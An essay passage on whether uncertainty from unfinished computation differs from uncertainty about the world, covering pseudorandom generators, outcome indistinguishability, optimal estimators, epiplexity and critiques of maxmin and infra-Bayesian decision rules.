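People may not separate the two kinds cleanly either. In 2016, Jaromír Kovářík, Dan Levin and Tao Wang had people in a laboratory choose among simple lotteries, more complicated lotteries with known odds, and one that resembled Ellsberg's urn. They concluded that a dislike of complexity affects such choices separately from a dislike of ambiguity. Some behaviour that economists attribute to Knightian uncertainty may therefore be a response to a hard calculation. Because the experiment studied how people choose, it doesn't show that a rational agent should avoid complexity or ambiguity.

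### A generator that passes for a coin

In one case from cryptography, the agent cannot apply the test at all. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a machine-learning library that makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

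Let G be a generator that turns k random bits into n bits. G is pseudorandom if, for every polynomial-time test D that outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| is negligible,

where s is a random seed and u is a string of n real coin tosses. "Negligible" means that, as k grows, the difference eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of k. In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction: no polynomial-time program that has seen the string so far can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

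Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, and an agent that knows the generator's code wants to know whether a stream comes from it or from fair coin flips. With unlimited computing power, the agent could run all 2^128 seeds and compare their outputs with the stream. After 200 bits, the chance that coin flips would match any of these outputs is at most 2^128/2^200 = 2^(−72), less than one in a billion trillion. If a seed matched, the agent would be practically certain of the source and of the remaining 999,800 bits. But a computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

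The table gives each observer's uncertainty about the whole stream before seeing any of it, with one fair coin toss counting as one bit.

| Observer | Stream from the generator | Stream from a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power, seed unknown | 128 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Limited computing power, seed known | 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Limited computing power, seed unknown | About 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

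The entry of about a million bits follows the pattern of a theorem by Finzi and colleagues. If a test's advantage is at most ε(k), the uncertainty of a polynomial-time observer about the generator's output is more than n − 2 − n·ε(k) bits. (The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so a fixed length of 128 bits only illustrates it.)

A limited observer without the seed can't predict the next bit any better by studying the first half-million bits or by doing any feasible amount of thinking. The same is true of the coin. The observer therefore can't tell from its failure to improve which source it faces, although by the repaired definition nearly all of the uncertainty is computational for the seeded source and none of it is for the coin.

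An agent that only has to act on the stream loses nothing by confusing the two sources. Finzi and colleagues use the example of quicksort, a sorting program that can use random choices. If it ran noticeably slower on pseudorandom bits than on truly random ones, anyone could tell the two apart by timing it. If some feasible strategy won noticeably more than half of its even-money bets on the generator, counting the wins would also tell them apart. No feasible test can do this, so the agent should give each bit a probability of 1/2 whichever source it has.

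A bookie who knows the seed can still win every bet, as can one who has peeked at a coin. A Bayesian handles both cases by treating the offer of a bet as evidence. Kosoy's walker does this implicitly, accepting the bet only because the friend is bad at mental arithmetic and had probably never seen the car before.

An agent can still recognize a computational question when somebody states it as one. The 2014 agent knows that its doubt about E(U) is computational because E(U) has a mathematical definition. An agent facing a stream of data has no such definition to go by.

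### Whether such generators exist

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but any efficient program has only a negligible probability of reversing it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls the existence of one-way functions a long-standing open conjecture, since proving it would also prove that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

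If P equalled NP, the limited observer's difficulty would disappear. A proposed seed is easy to check by running the generator, so there would also be a fast way to find one. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo called this world Algorithmica, the first of five possible worlds he described in 1995, according to Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022). Secure cryptography is impossible there. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but one-way functions might still not exist, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in typical ones.

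The assumption is closely related to the agent's question. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a low value means the string has structure. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) reports a proof by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that one-way functions exist exactly when a certain version of this quantity is hard to compute, in a specific sense. So in at least one precise form, asking whether a limited agent can tell structure from noise is equivalent to asking whether secure cryptography is possible.

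The assumption might seem weaker since October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses.

But pseudorandom generators require only that no attack runs in polynomial time, and the new algorithms are far slower than polynomial time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe them in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* as slightly subexponential. A running time of 2^(n/log n), for example, would refute the exponential time hypothesis but still grow faster than any polynomial. Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no 3-SAT algorithm runs in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0.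 This weaker hypothesis would still imply that P and NP differ. P versus NP remains open, so the existence of pseudorandom generators is still unproved.

The refutation does show that experts can misjudge what is hard. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, says that the result doesn't threaten security now but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption. A month later, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice-based encryption, which many had expected to resist quantum computers. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a machine with more atoms than the observable universe contains, and it doesn't affect RSA, the more common method. If an attack broke one generator, the example would need a longer seed or a different generator, and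 it would stop counting against the test only if a method broke every generator.

An older case, described in Quanta Magazine, shows how a classification can change without any change in the data. In 1868, the mathematician Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, declared the Vigenère cipher unbreakable. A German officer, Friedrich Kasiski, had broken it five years earlier. Kasiski could read a long message in this cipher without the key, while Dodgson saw only noise and had no way of knowing that thinking would have helped.

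The argument might survive in a weaker form even if one-way functions did not exist. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have built weaker tools that they believe are secure against, for instance, attackers limited to quadratic time. An agent with too little time to break them would be in the same position as the observer without the seed.

### Predictions that no feasible test can refute

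Outside cryptography, an agent rarely has a reason to suspect a hidden seed. It predicts outcomes for patients, borrowers or storms, and these outcomes might be matters of chance or might follow from details too complicated to work out. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, model this by having Nature assign each individual i a probability p*ᵢ and then draw the outcome. It is possible that every p*ᵢ is 0 or 1, in which case nothing is random. They note that observed outcomes alone can't reveal whether this is the case.

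Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive for five years and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient program can tell from the records which are which. The best computationally feasible prediction is then 1/2 for every patient. An observer with limited computing power could not distinguish this case from one in which a fair coin toss determined whether each patient survived.

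Dwork and colleagues turn this into a standard for predictors. A predictor p̃ is outcome indistinguishable, for a class of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where o* is the real outcome for a random individual i and õ is an outcome drawn with the predicted probability p̃ᵢ. A medical board that audits survival forecasts might run such tests on real records and on simulated ones. In the basic version, the board sees only patients and outcomes. Stricter versions also let it see the predictions for those patients, query the predictor about any patient, or read the predictor's code.

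For the two versions without queries or code, a suitable predictor always exists, however complicated Nature is. If the tests are circuits with at most s components, a predictor with on the order of s/ε² components is enough. A predictor that passes when the board sees the predictions is also calibrated within every large enough group that slightly simpler tests can pick out, such as smokers over 60.

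This supports the view that one probability can cover both kinds of uncertainty. The predictor's single number passes every test in the class, and its users don't need to know how much of the uncertainty comes from chance. This is also a reply to Knight's complaint about cases too unusual to group with others, since each patient may have a unique record.

With ε = 0.01, however, the factor 1/ε² is 10,000, so the predictor may have to be thousands of times larger than the tests it passes. An agent that uses all its computing power to predict therefore has a guarantee only against much weaker tests, not against the best test it could run itself. When the tests can query the predictor or read its code, Dwork and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions, the predictor's size can't always be polynomial in both the size of the tests and 1/ε.

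The definition also averages over a population. Predictions can be badly wrong for a group that makes up less than 1% of patients without any test exceeding a tolerance of 0.01. Knight's manufacturer, deciding whether to enlarge one factory, may belong to a group this small or to no sampled population at all.

### The best estimate in polynomial time

Logical induction gave unfinished calculations a price but promised nothing about the price on any particular day. Kosoy has a different standard, which compares an estimator with its rivals on problems of the same size. The problems are yes-or-no questions x drawn from a known distribution, with f(x) equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if every other polynomial-time program Q satisfies

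E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + a negligible amount.

Squared error is a standard score for probabilities, and a forecaster minimizes the average score by reporting the true chance. P may still be wrong about many questions, as long as no polynomial-time rival does noticeably better.

If one-way functions exist, a bounded reasoner's best estimate can be no better than chance. Suppose such a function scrambles a random string into a code that in principle determines the string. Cryptographers can choose a yes-or-no question that is easy to answer from the string but that nobody can feasibly answer better than chance from the code. Kosoy proves that the constant estimate 1/2, which has an average squared error of exactly 1/4, is optimal for a problem of this kind.

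Optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, they are calibrated. If two events are mutually exclusive, the sum of their estimates is a good estimate of the probability that one of them occurs. Conditional probability and independence also have counterparts. Two mathematical facts can count as independent if learning one gives no information about the other that a polynomial-time program can use, even though an ideal reasoner would know both.

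Optimal estimators don't always exist under the strictest definition, but they do exist under a somewhat looser one for problems where a program can generate random examples along with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates a large set of these examples, runs every short program on them, and keeps the program with the smallest squared error. This is another problem for the looking-versus-thinking test, because the agent uses ordinary statistics to reduce its uncertainty about a calculation, learning from a sample without ever looking at the outside world.

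When an optimal estimator exists, it is essentially unique. The agent's uncertainty then comes entirely from limited computation, and a single probability is enough to represent it. So computational uncertainty isn't always Knightian in the modern sense.

The probability depends on the distribution the question is drawn from, though. The walker's 22% makes sense for a plate on a passing car, but not for a number the friend had written down at home after an evening of factoring. Whether an odd perfect number exists is a single question that isn't drawn from any obvious distribution, and Kosoy thinks it much less clear that such statements have a meaningful probability.

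Whether an uncertainty comes with odds seems to be separate from whether it is about the world. A die and Ellsberg's urn both concern the world, but only the die comes with odds. Likewise, the number plate and the odd perfect number are both matters of arithmetic, but only the number plate comes with odds.

### What more computing time can reveal

An agent might still hope to measure how much of its uncertainty is computational. The quantities that Finzi and colleagues define come close to such a measure. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimizes

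length of P + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data once the model is known. When their sum is at its minimum, the first term is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is called time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what the observer still can't predict.

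Epiplexity measures what a computationally bounded observer can learn from data, and time-bounded entropy measures what it can't. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. For a polynomial-time observer, a million bits from a good pseudorandom generator have nearly the same values. These quantities therefore don't distinguish real chance from a computation the observer hasn't finished.

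Subtracting the source's ordinary entropy would isolate the computational part, leaving about 999,872 bits for the generator with a 128-bit seed and none for the coin. But an agent can do this only if it knows the source's true distribution, which is what it was trying to find out.

Any agent can use a cruder method: spend more time on data it already has and check whether it can describe the data more briefly. A million digits of pi look like noise to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, but an agent that finds a formula for pi can replace them with one short program. That agent learns that its earlier uncertainty was computational.

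If the agent fails to shorten the description, it learns very little. *The program is still there* (2026) proves a strong form of this, assuming one-way functions exist. For large l, there are strings of l² bits that each have a fast program of barely more than l bits, but any polynomial-time search has at most a negligible chance of finding a fast program half the string's length or shorter. For example, if l = 1,000, a program of roughly 1,000 bits quickly prints the million-bit string, but the search has almost no chance of finding a fast program of 500,000 bits or fewer.

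An agent can therefore discover that an uncertainty was computational by resolving it, but it can't establish by further thought that an uncertainty is about the world. The agent may also resolve a computational uncertainty by receiving information instead of thinking longer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) discusses risk models that learn from a deterministic market simulator without knowing its code. Giving such a model the code can leave it little structure to learn, so reading one document may replace a long computation.

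### Evidence that resists weighing

All these results concern where data come from, but the two kinds of uncertainty can also be distinguished by why an agent's probabilities are imprecise. The statistician Peter Walley described two reasons why they might be. The evidence may be indeterminate, as with the undisclosed balls in Ellsberg's urn, so that a range of probabilities would remain open even after a complete analysis. Or the agent's assessment of the evidence may be incomplete, as with the narrow interval for 2/π in the circle example, so that more analysis would shrink the range.

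The pseudorandom generator is not a counterexample to this distinction. An agent facing either the generator or the coin has good reason to give each bit a probability of 1/2, so it has no range of probabilities to explain. Walley's question arises only when the agent's reasons don't determine a single probability.

Some defenders of imprecise beliefs make a related objection to Kosoy's argument for incomplete hypotheses. Almost every environment is more complex than the agents in it, so this fact alone can't show which of an agent's beliefs should be imprecise. An agent is simpler than the world both when it bets on a die and when it judges whether a new law will do more good than harm over a century. Only in the second case do the considerations seem too different to weigh against each other, and that difficulty doesn't depend on whether the agent's hypotheses include the true environment.

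One reply is that beliefs should be imprecise only when the imprecision is large enough to justify a more complicated model. Another is the argument from the dinosaur fossil, that an agent forced to choose needs a best guess. Defenders of imprecise beliefs answer that a forced guess isn't a belief. A hiker who has to pick a path at an unmarked fork can go left without thinking that the left path is more likely to be the correct one. They also consider it circular to argue that precise beliefs lead to better decisions if "better" means higher expected utility under those same beliefs.

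The objection to Kosoy seems right, though limited. The complexity of the world explains why an agent's hypotheses leave things out, but not why its evidence fails to settle a particular question.

But to apply Walley's distinction, an agent has to know when its assessment is complete. If a foundation has studied the law for a year and remains undecided, the evidence might not settle the question, or the foundation might have missed a decisive argument. If its estimate changed with each month of study, further study would probably change it again. If the estimate stopped changing months ago, the foundation may have finished, or it may still be missing an argument, as Dodgson was with the Vigenère cipher.

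## Whether uncomputed uncertainty justifies worst-case decisions

A foundation that is still undecided about a law after a year of study has to act anyway. It needs to know whether its uncertainty comes from its evidence or its analysis only if it would act differently in the two cases. The usual proposal is for an agent to average over its Bayesian uncertainty and apply the maxmin rule to its Knightian uncertainty. The 2014 proposal extended this to calculation, so that the agent assumes the worst about whatever it has not worked out. But a rule that suits missing evidence, such as the unknown contents of an urn, may not suit an unfinished calculation.

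### What the maxmin axioms assume

The standard defence of the maxmin rule is a theorem in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). The theorem concerns an agent who ranks acts, where an act gives a prize, or a lottery with known odds, in each possible state of the world. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a fair-coin lottery between their results.

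| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse |
| Monotonicity | If f's result is at least as good as g's in every state, f ranks at least as high as g |
| Certainty-independence | Mixing two acts with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order |
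| Uncertainty aversion | If two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent isn't indifferent between all acts |

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some credal set. The sixth axiom makes that set unique.

In ordinary expected utility theory, the independence axiom requires that mixing two acts with any third act leave the preference between them unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging, in which one act does well when another does badly. They therefore use a weaker axiom, which requires independence only for mixtures with an act that has the same outcome in every state.

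The pessimism comes from the axiom of uncertainty aversion. An agent that satisfied the other axioms but never preferred a mixture of two equally good acts to the acts themselves would rank acts by their highest expected utility. The theorem therefore shows how an agent that values hedging must choose, but not that a rational agent must value hedging.

The theorem also derives the credal set from the agent's choices and doesn't tell the agent which distributions to put in it. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their axioms to a rule for statisticians proposed by Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called it reasonable when a prior does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter. The 2014 agent has Solomonoff's weights as its prior and lacks only the result of a sum, so Wald's condition doesn't clearly apply to it.

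### Two bets on a coin of unknown bias

A coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent has no probabilities for the values in that range. Bet 1 costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if the coin lands heads. Bet 2 costs the same and pays $1.10 if it lands tails.

If the chance of heads is 0.4, bet 1 has an expected gain of 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50 = −6 cents. If the chance is 0.6, the expected gain is 16 cents. For bet 2, these two values are swapped. A maxmin agent therefore rejects either bet on its own. It accepts both together, because they cost $1.00 and pay $1.10 however the coin lands, a gain of 10 cents.

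No single probability of heads fits this behaviour. A Bayesian rejects bet 1 only if the probability of heads is below about 0.455, and bet 2 only if it is above about 0.545.

A participant in the 2014 discussion added a fair coin that decides which bet the agent gets. Suppose the agent has to accept or reject before the fair coin lands. If p is the unknown coin's chance of heads, the expected gain from accepting is

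1/2 × (1.10p − 0.50) + 1/2 × (1.10(1 − p) − 0.50) = 0.05.

The gain is 5 cents whatever p is, so the agent accepts. But if it first sees how the fair coin landed, it faces a single bet with a worst case of −6 cents and rejects it. An agent that foresees this would pay almost 5 cents not to see the result. A Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information in a game like this, where nobody reacts to what the agent knows.

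Another participant doubted that the unknown chance cancels out, since the agent ends up with only one of the bets. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that the order of events matters. If the unknown coin is tossed first, tossing the fair coin is a hedge, because the agent gains 5 cents on average whether the unknown coin shows heads or tails. If the fair coin is tossed first, it only determines which uncertain bet the agent will face. The agent then averages two worst cases of −6 cents and rejects the offer, whether or not it sees how the fair coin lands.

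This removes the reason to avoid information, but only when the fair coin comes first. The agent also values the same pair of independent tosses at 5 cents in one order and −6 cents in the other, which is hard to defend as rational.

Their model also lets the agent narrow its credal set at a cost. On one interpretation, this is the cost of contemplating which distributions are unreasonable. The set's width would then depend partly on how much thinking the agent was willing to do, as the width of an expectation interval does.

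### Choosing a policy in advance

A defender of the maxmin rule can reply that the agent goes wrong by re-evaluating the bets after the fair coin lands. It could instead choose a complete policy at the start and stick to it. In the worst case, accepting whichever bet comes up is worth 5 cents, accepting only bet 1 is worth −3 cents, and rejecting both is worth nothing. The agent therefore chooses to accept whichever bet comes up, and it has no reason to avoid seeing the coin. Diffractor and Vanessa's update rule has a similar purpose, since it makes the agent remember what it would have expected in the branch that didn't happen.

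However, the agent now acts like a Bayesian who thinks the unknown coin is fair. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain why this happens more generally by treating the choice of a worst-case policy as a game in which nature picks the prior that is worst for the agent. When the game has an equilibrium, the agent's policy is the one a Bayesian with that prior would choose.

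This least favourable prior changes with the problem. It puts the chance of heads at 0.4 if only bet 1 is offered and at 0.6 if only bet 2 is offered. When the fair coin decides, any chance of heads between about 0.455 and 0.545 supports the agent's policy. The agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian in each problem but has no stable belief across problems.

The agent also has to follow the policy after learning something that makes the policy unattractive. Lim and Park give the example of a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug that satisfies the rule. An agent that can't bind itself may abandon its policy in the same way.

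When the uncertainty is about a computation, it is also unclear what counts as "in advance". One participant imagined an agent whose world is a program. The program might offer the agent only bet 1 or only bet 2, or it might split into two copies and offer one bet in each. The agent chooses its policy in advance, but first computes as many logical facts as it can. If it works out that the program offers only one bet, it rejects that bet.

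The difficulty appears when we replace the fair coin with the parity of a remote digit of pi. An agent that chooses its policy before computing the digit accepts the bet and expects to gain 5 cents. If it computes the digit first, it rejects the bet. The agent would therefore pay to avoid the calculation, as it paid to avoid seeing the coin. It could commit to a policy before doing any mathematics, but it needs some mathematics to evaluate policies, and the maxmin rule doesn't specify how much to do before committing.

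### Assuming the worst about an unfinished history

The 2014 proposal gave an unfinished history x the value of its worst continuation:

U(x) = inf U(xy), over all infinite continuations y.

"Inf" stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound on the utilities of the continuations.

The purpose was to prevent endless procrastination. The agent in the earlier example gets utility 1 − 1/t for pressing a button at step t and 0 for never pressing it. If it valued an unfinished history by its best continuation, waiting would always seem worth almost 1, and it would never press. If it uses the worst continuation and looks only 100 steps ahead, waiting beyond step 100 is worth 0, so it plans to press at step 100, for a utility of 0.99.

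But if the agent always looks 100 steps ahead, it postpones pressing at every step. The proposal therefore also discounted the future to make the utility function upper semicontinuous. This means that if a sequence of histories agrees with a limiting history for longer and longer, the limiting history is worth at least as much as the limit of their utilities. The button violates this condition without a discount, but satisfies it with one that eventually makes late presses almost worthless.

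Once the utility function has this property, the agent no longer needs pessimism to avoid procrastinating. Valuing unfinished histories by their best continuations also preserves the property if there are finitely many possible observations and actions at each step. The proposer acknowledged that the worst-case formula was sufficient but not necessary.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose essays had prompted the discussion, raised a different problem. For every unfinished history, some program continues it into a catastrophe. Such a program is usually long, so Solomonoff's mixture gives it little weight, but a worst-case decision rule ignores these weights.

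Suppose rewards run from 0 for hell to 1 for the best possible life, an empty universe counts as 1/2, and the reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). A program prints three rewards of 1 and then stops. If the universe ends there, the history is worth 7/8 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 15/16. The worst-case formula values it at 7/8, because it assumes hell at every later step. If that hellish continuation has a probability of 2^(−50) and the universe otherwise ends, the expected value is below 15/16 by less than one part in 10^16.

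The proposer conceded that the formula was not very attractive, since a universe that ends seems better than one that turns into hell. This reasoning assumes that the world ends when the program stops producing output. On Wyeth and Hutter's reading, only the prediction ends, so the world could still turn into hell or continue as usual.

In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal essay on the same research, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic even under Knightian uncertainty, but suggests a technical one in a footnote. If a program can calculate how bad each continuation could get, a short program can wait for a particular simple history and then always print the observation that leads towards the worst outcome. Because this program is short, the mixture gives the worst continuation substantial probability.

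This partly answers Soares, since catastrophe may be less improbable than it seems. But if a program can calculate how good each continuation could get, a similar program leads to the best outcome. The argument therefore supports giving some weight to both extremes, which an agent that averages over the mixture already does.

A reader of Wyeth's essay defended a milder pessimism, arguing that an agent can't steer the things about which it has Knightian uncertainty. They will therefore probably turn out about average, which is much worse than the results the agent gets where it has control. But this argument only supports expecting average outcomes rather than the worst ones.

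### Caution about one kind of uncertainty

Soares rejects the maxmin rule in the essay *Knightian uncertainty*, partly because it doesn't provide the caution that makes it appealing. In one example, a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average: gain $3) | Gain $2 |
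| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average: gain $5) | Gain $10 |

The odds inside the drawers are known, and only the choice of box is Knightian. If dollars measure utility, the worst-case expected gain is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the maxmin rule selects drawer A. The player then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. A Bayesian who cares only about expected dollars would take drawer B unless they gave box 1 a probability above 5/6.

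Soares's remedy for recklessness is to measure utility correctly. Most people would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for an even chance of $2,000,001, because losing a million dollars would hurt them far more than gaining a million would help. Expected utility already accounts for this difference. But Soares accepts worst-case thinking as a rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident.

In another example, a tennis match is over, and a trusted friend has given the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player named Anabel won. The agent hasn't worked out whether the sentence is true. With enough thought, the agent would assign it a probability of 0 or 1, so the agent might treat the whole range from 0 to 1 as Knightian. Soares points out that under the maxmin rule the agent would then refuse a bet on the player of its choice, even at odds of a billion to one.

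Under this rule, the agent could still accept a bet by tossing a fair coin to choose the player, an option Soares doesn't discuss. Since the match is over, this is a hedge in Akita and Nakamura's sense, because the agent has an even chance of winning the bet whoever won the match. But once the coin lands, the agent has to bet on a particular player, and if it re-evaluates the bet, it will refuse again. If the bookie offers a bet on Anabel alone, the agent can't hedge and refuses at any odds.

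Soares also objects that the maxmin rule treats the agent's own ignorance as a feature of the world. An agent that follows it acts as though an opponent will see its choice and then settle the open question in whichever way is worst for the agent. This can be sensible if there is such an opponent, like Omega in the game with two questions. But no opponent can change whether program D halts, and the sum that defines E(U) has the same result whatever the agent does.

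An opponent, such as the bookie who knows a generator's seed, could still choose which bets to offer. The agent would then have reason to be cautious because of what the opponent knows, not because its own calculation is unfinished.

### The value of a guaranteed minimum

Kosoy defends the maxmin rule by arguing that it lets a bounded agent learn something it can rely on. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave unspecified. For example, once it has learned a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, it can plan without constantly preparing for one.

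The regret bound for robust bandits is a guarantee of this kind. *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory* announces a paper, with Diffractor as first author, that extends such bounds to a much wider range of decision problems. The paper's algorithm forms beliefs in a way that resembles logical induction and then acts on them.

Kosoy has also asked which decision rules permit this kind of learning. A class of hypotheses is learnable under a rule if, for a sufficiently patient agent, a single learning policy does almost as well by that rule as the best policy for whichever hypothesis is true. Some natural classes are learnable under maxmin. Some other rules do not permit such learning, including one that adds the worst-case values of two separate reward functions.

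Like maxmin, rules that average the worst and best cases in fixed proportions meet the learnability requirement, as do rules that effectively assume nature is on the agent's side. Kosoy left open whether any others do. Requiring learnability therefore narrows the choice of rules but doesn't require a pessimistic one.

It also matters whether the agent gets feedback. A bandit learner plays many rounds and sees the result of each, but the 2014 agent may never find out whether a program halts, so it can't learn E(U) by trial and error. Its guarantee is instead a proven lower bound, like the ones AIXItl uses.

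Such a guarantee can greatly reduce expected utility. In the four-program example, where E(U) lay between 0.35 and 0.60, a maxmin agent would give up this prospect for a sure 0.36. It would gain 0.01 if E(U) was 0.35 but lose 0.24 if E(U) was 0.60.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in simple games

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., May 2026) presents what it describes as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. Given a single distribution and no Knightian uncertainty, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

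The first test of Knightian uncertainty has two arms that pay 1 or 0. The first arm's chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process sets both chances anew in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. In the worst case, the second arm averages 0.4 when the first would have averaged 0.7, so the agent earns 0.3 less per round than it would have from the first arm.

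The Bayesian agents in this test had priors that put all their weight on one corner of the allowed range. An agent that is certain the first arm is better always pulls it, and can lose up to 0.5 per round. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would choose the second arm too. The test therefore shows that a bad prior can lead to losses, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a credal set to avoid them.

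In their second test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against a player who knows the true world.

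| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with the right prior. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off 1% of the time. If so, the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in the median run.

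With those numbers, the trapped arm has an average reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky world. If q is the probability of a risky world, a Bayesian who knows which arm gives the higher reward values the trapped arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other at 0.3, and so avoids the trap whenever q is above 4%. The prior that failed put q at 1% in an environment where the true probability was 99%. A Bayesian who had no idea and chose 50% would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

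The setup also favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the trap is on the arm with the higher reward and the agent's hypotheses include the risky world. Without that hypothesis, its worst case wouldn't have included the trap. Neither test involves an unfinished calculation, so the results bear on worst-case decisions in general but not on the 2014 proposal's use of them. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

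### Other rules for a range of values

An agent that has only a range of expected values can use the minimax regret rule instead of the maxmin rule. Under minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, the agent compares each option with the best one it could have chosen had it known the true probabilities, then chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

For bet 1 alone, accepting could cost the agent 6 cents compared with rejecting, while rejecting could cost it 16 cents compared with accepting. Under this rule, which is less cautious than maxmin, the agent therefore accepts bet 1, and it accepts bet 2 alone for the same reason.

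But suppose the agent may take at most one of the two bets. If it takes bet 1 and the chance of heads is 0.4, it loses 6 cents when bet 2 would have gained 16, so its regret is 22 cents. Bet 2 has the same maximum regret. Rejecting both has a maximum regret of 16 cents, so if the agent can't randomize, it now rejects bet 1, which it would have accepted if bet 2 weren't available.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change how the others are ranked. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that such violations are very common under minimax regret. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that they never occur under maxmin, because the value it gives each option doesn't depend on the other options.

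Some researchers accept this drawback because maxmin can be uninformative. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), which studies how to interpret data from an unknown source, uses minimax regret because maxmin is trivial in its setting.

The Hurwicz rule gives the worst case a fixed weight α and the best case the rest:

value = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case.

With α = 1, this is the maxmin rule. With α = 1/2, either coin bet is worth 1/2 × (−6) + 1/2 × 16 = 5 cents, and the agent accepts. It accepts whenever α is below 8/11. The rule need not be purely pessimistic, but the agent must justify its choice of α, much as a Bayesian must justify a prior.

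The last column of the table shows the rules applied to the four-program example, where the agent can exchange a policy worth between 0.35 and 0.60 for a guaranteed 0.4.

| Rule | Bet 1 alone | Bet 1 or bet 2, but not both | Uncertain policy or a sure 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, using the middle of each range | Accepts | Accepts either | Keeps the policy |
| Maxmin | Rejects | Rejects both | Takes the sure 0.4 |
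| Minimax regret | Accepts | Rejects both | Keeps the policy |
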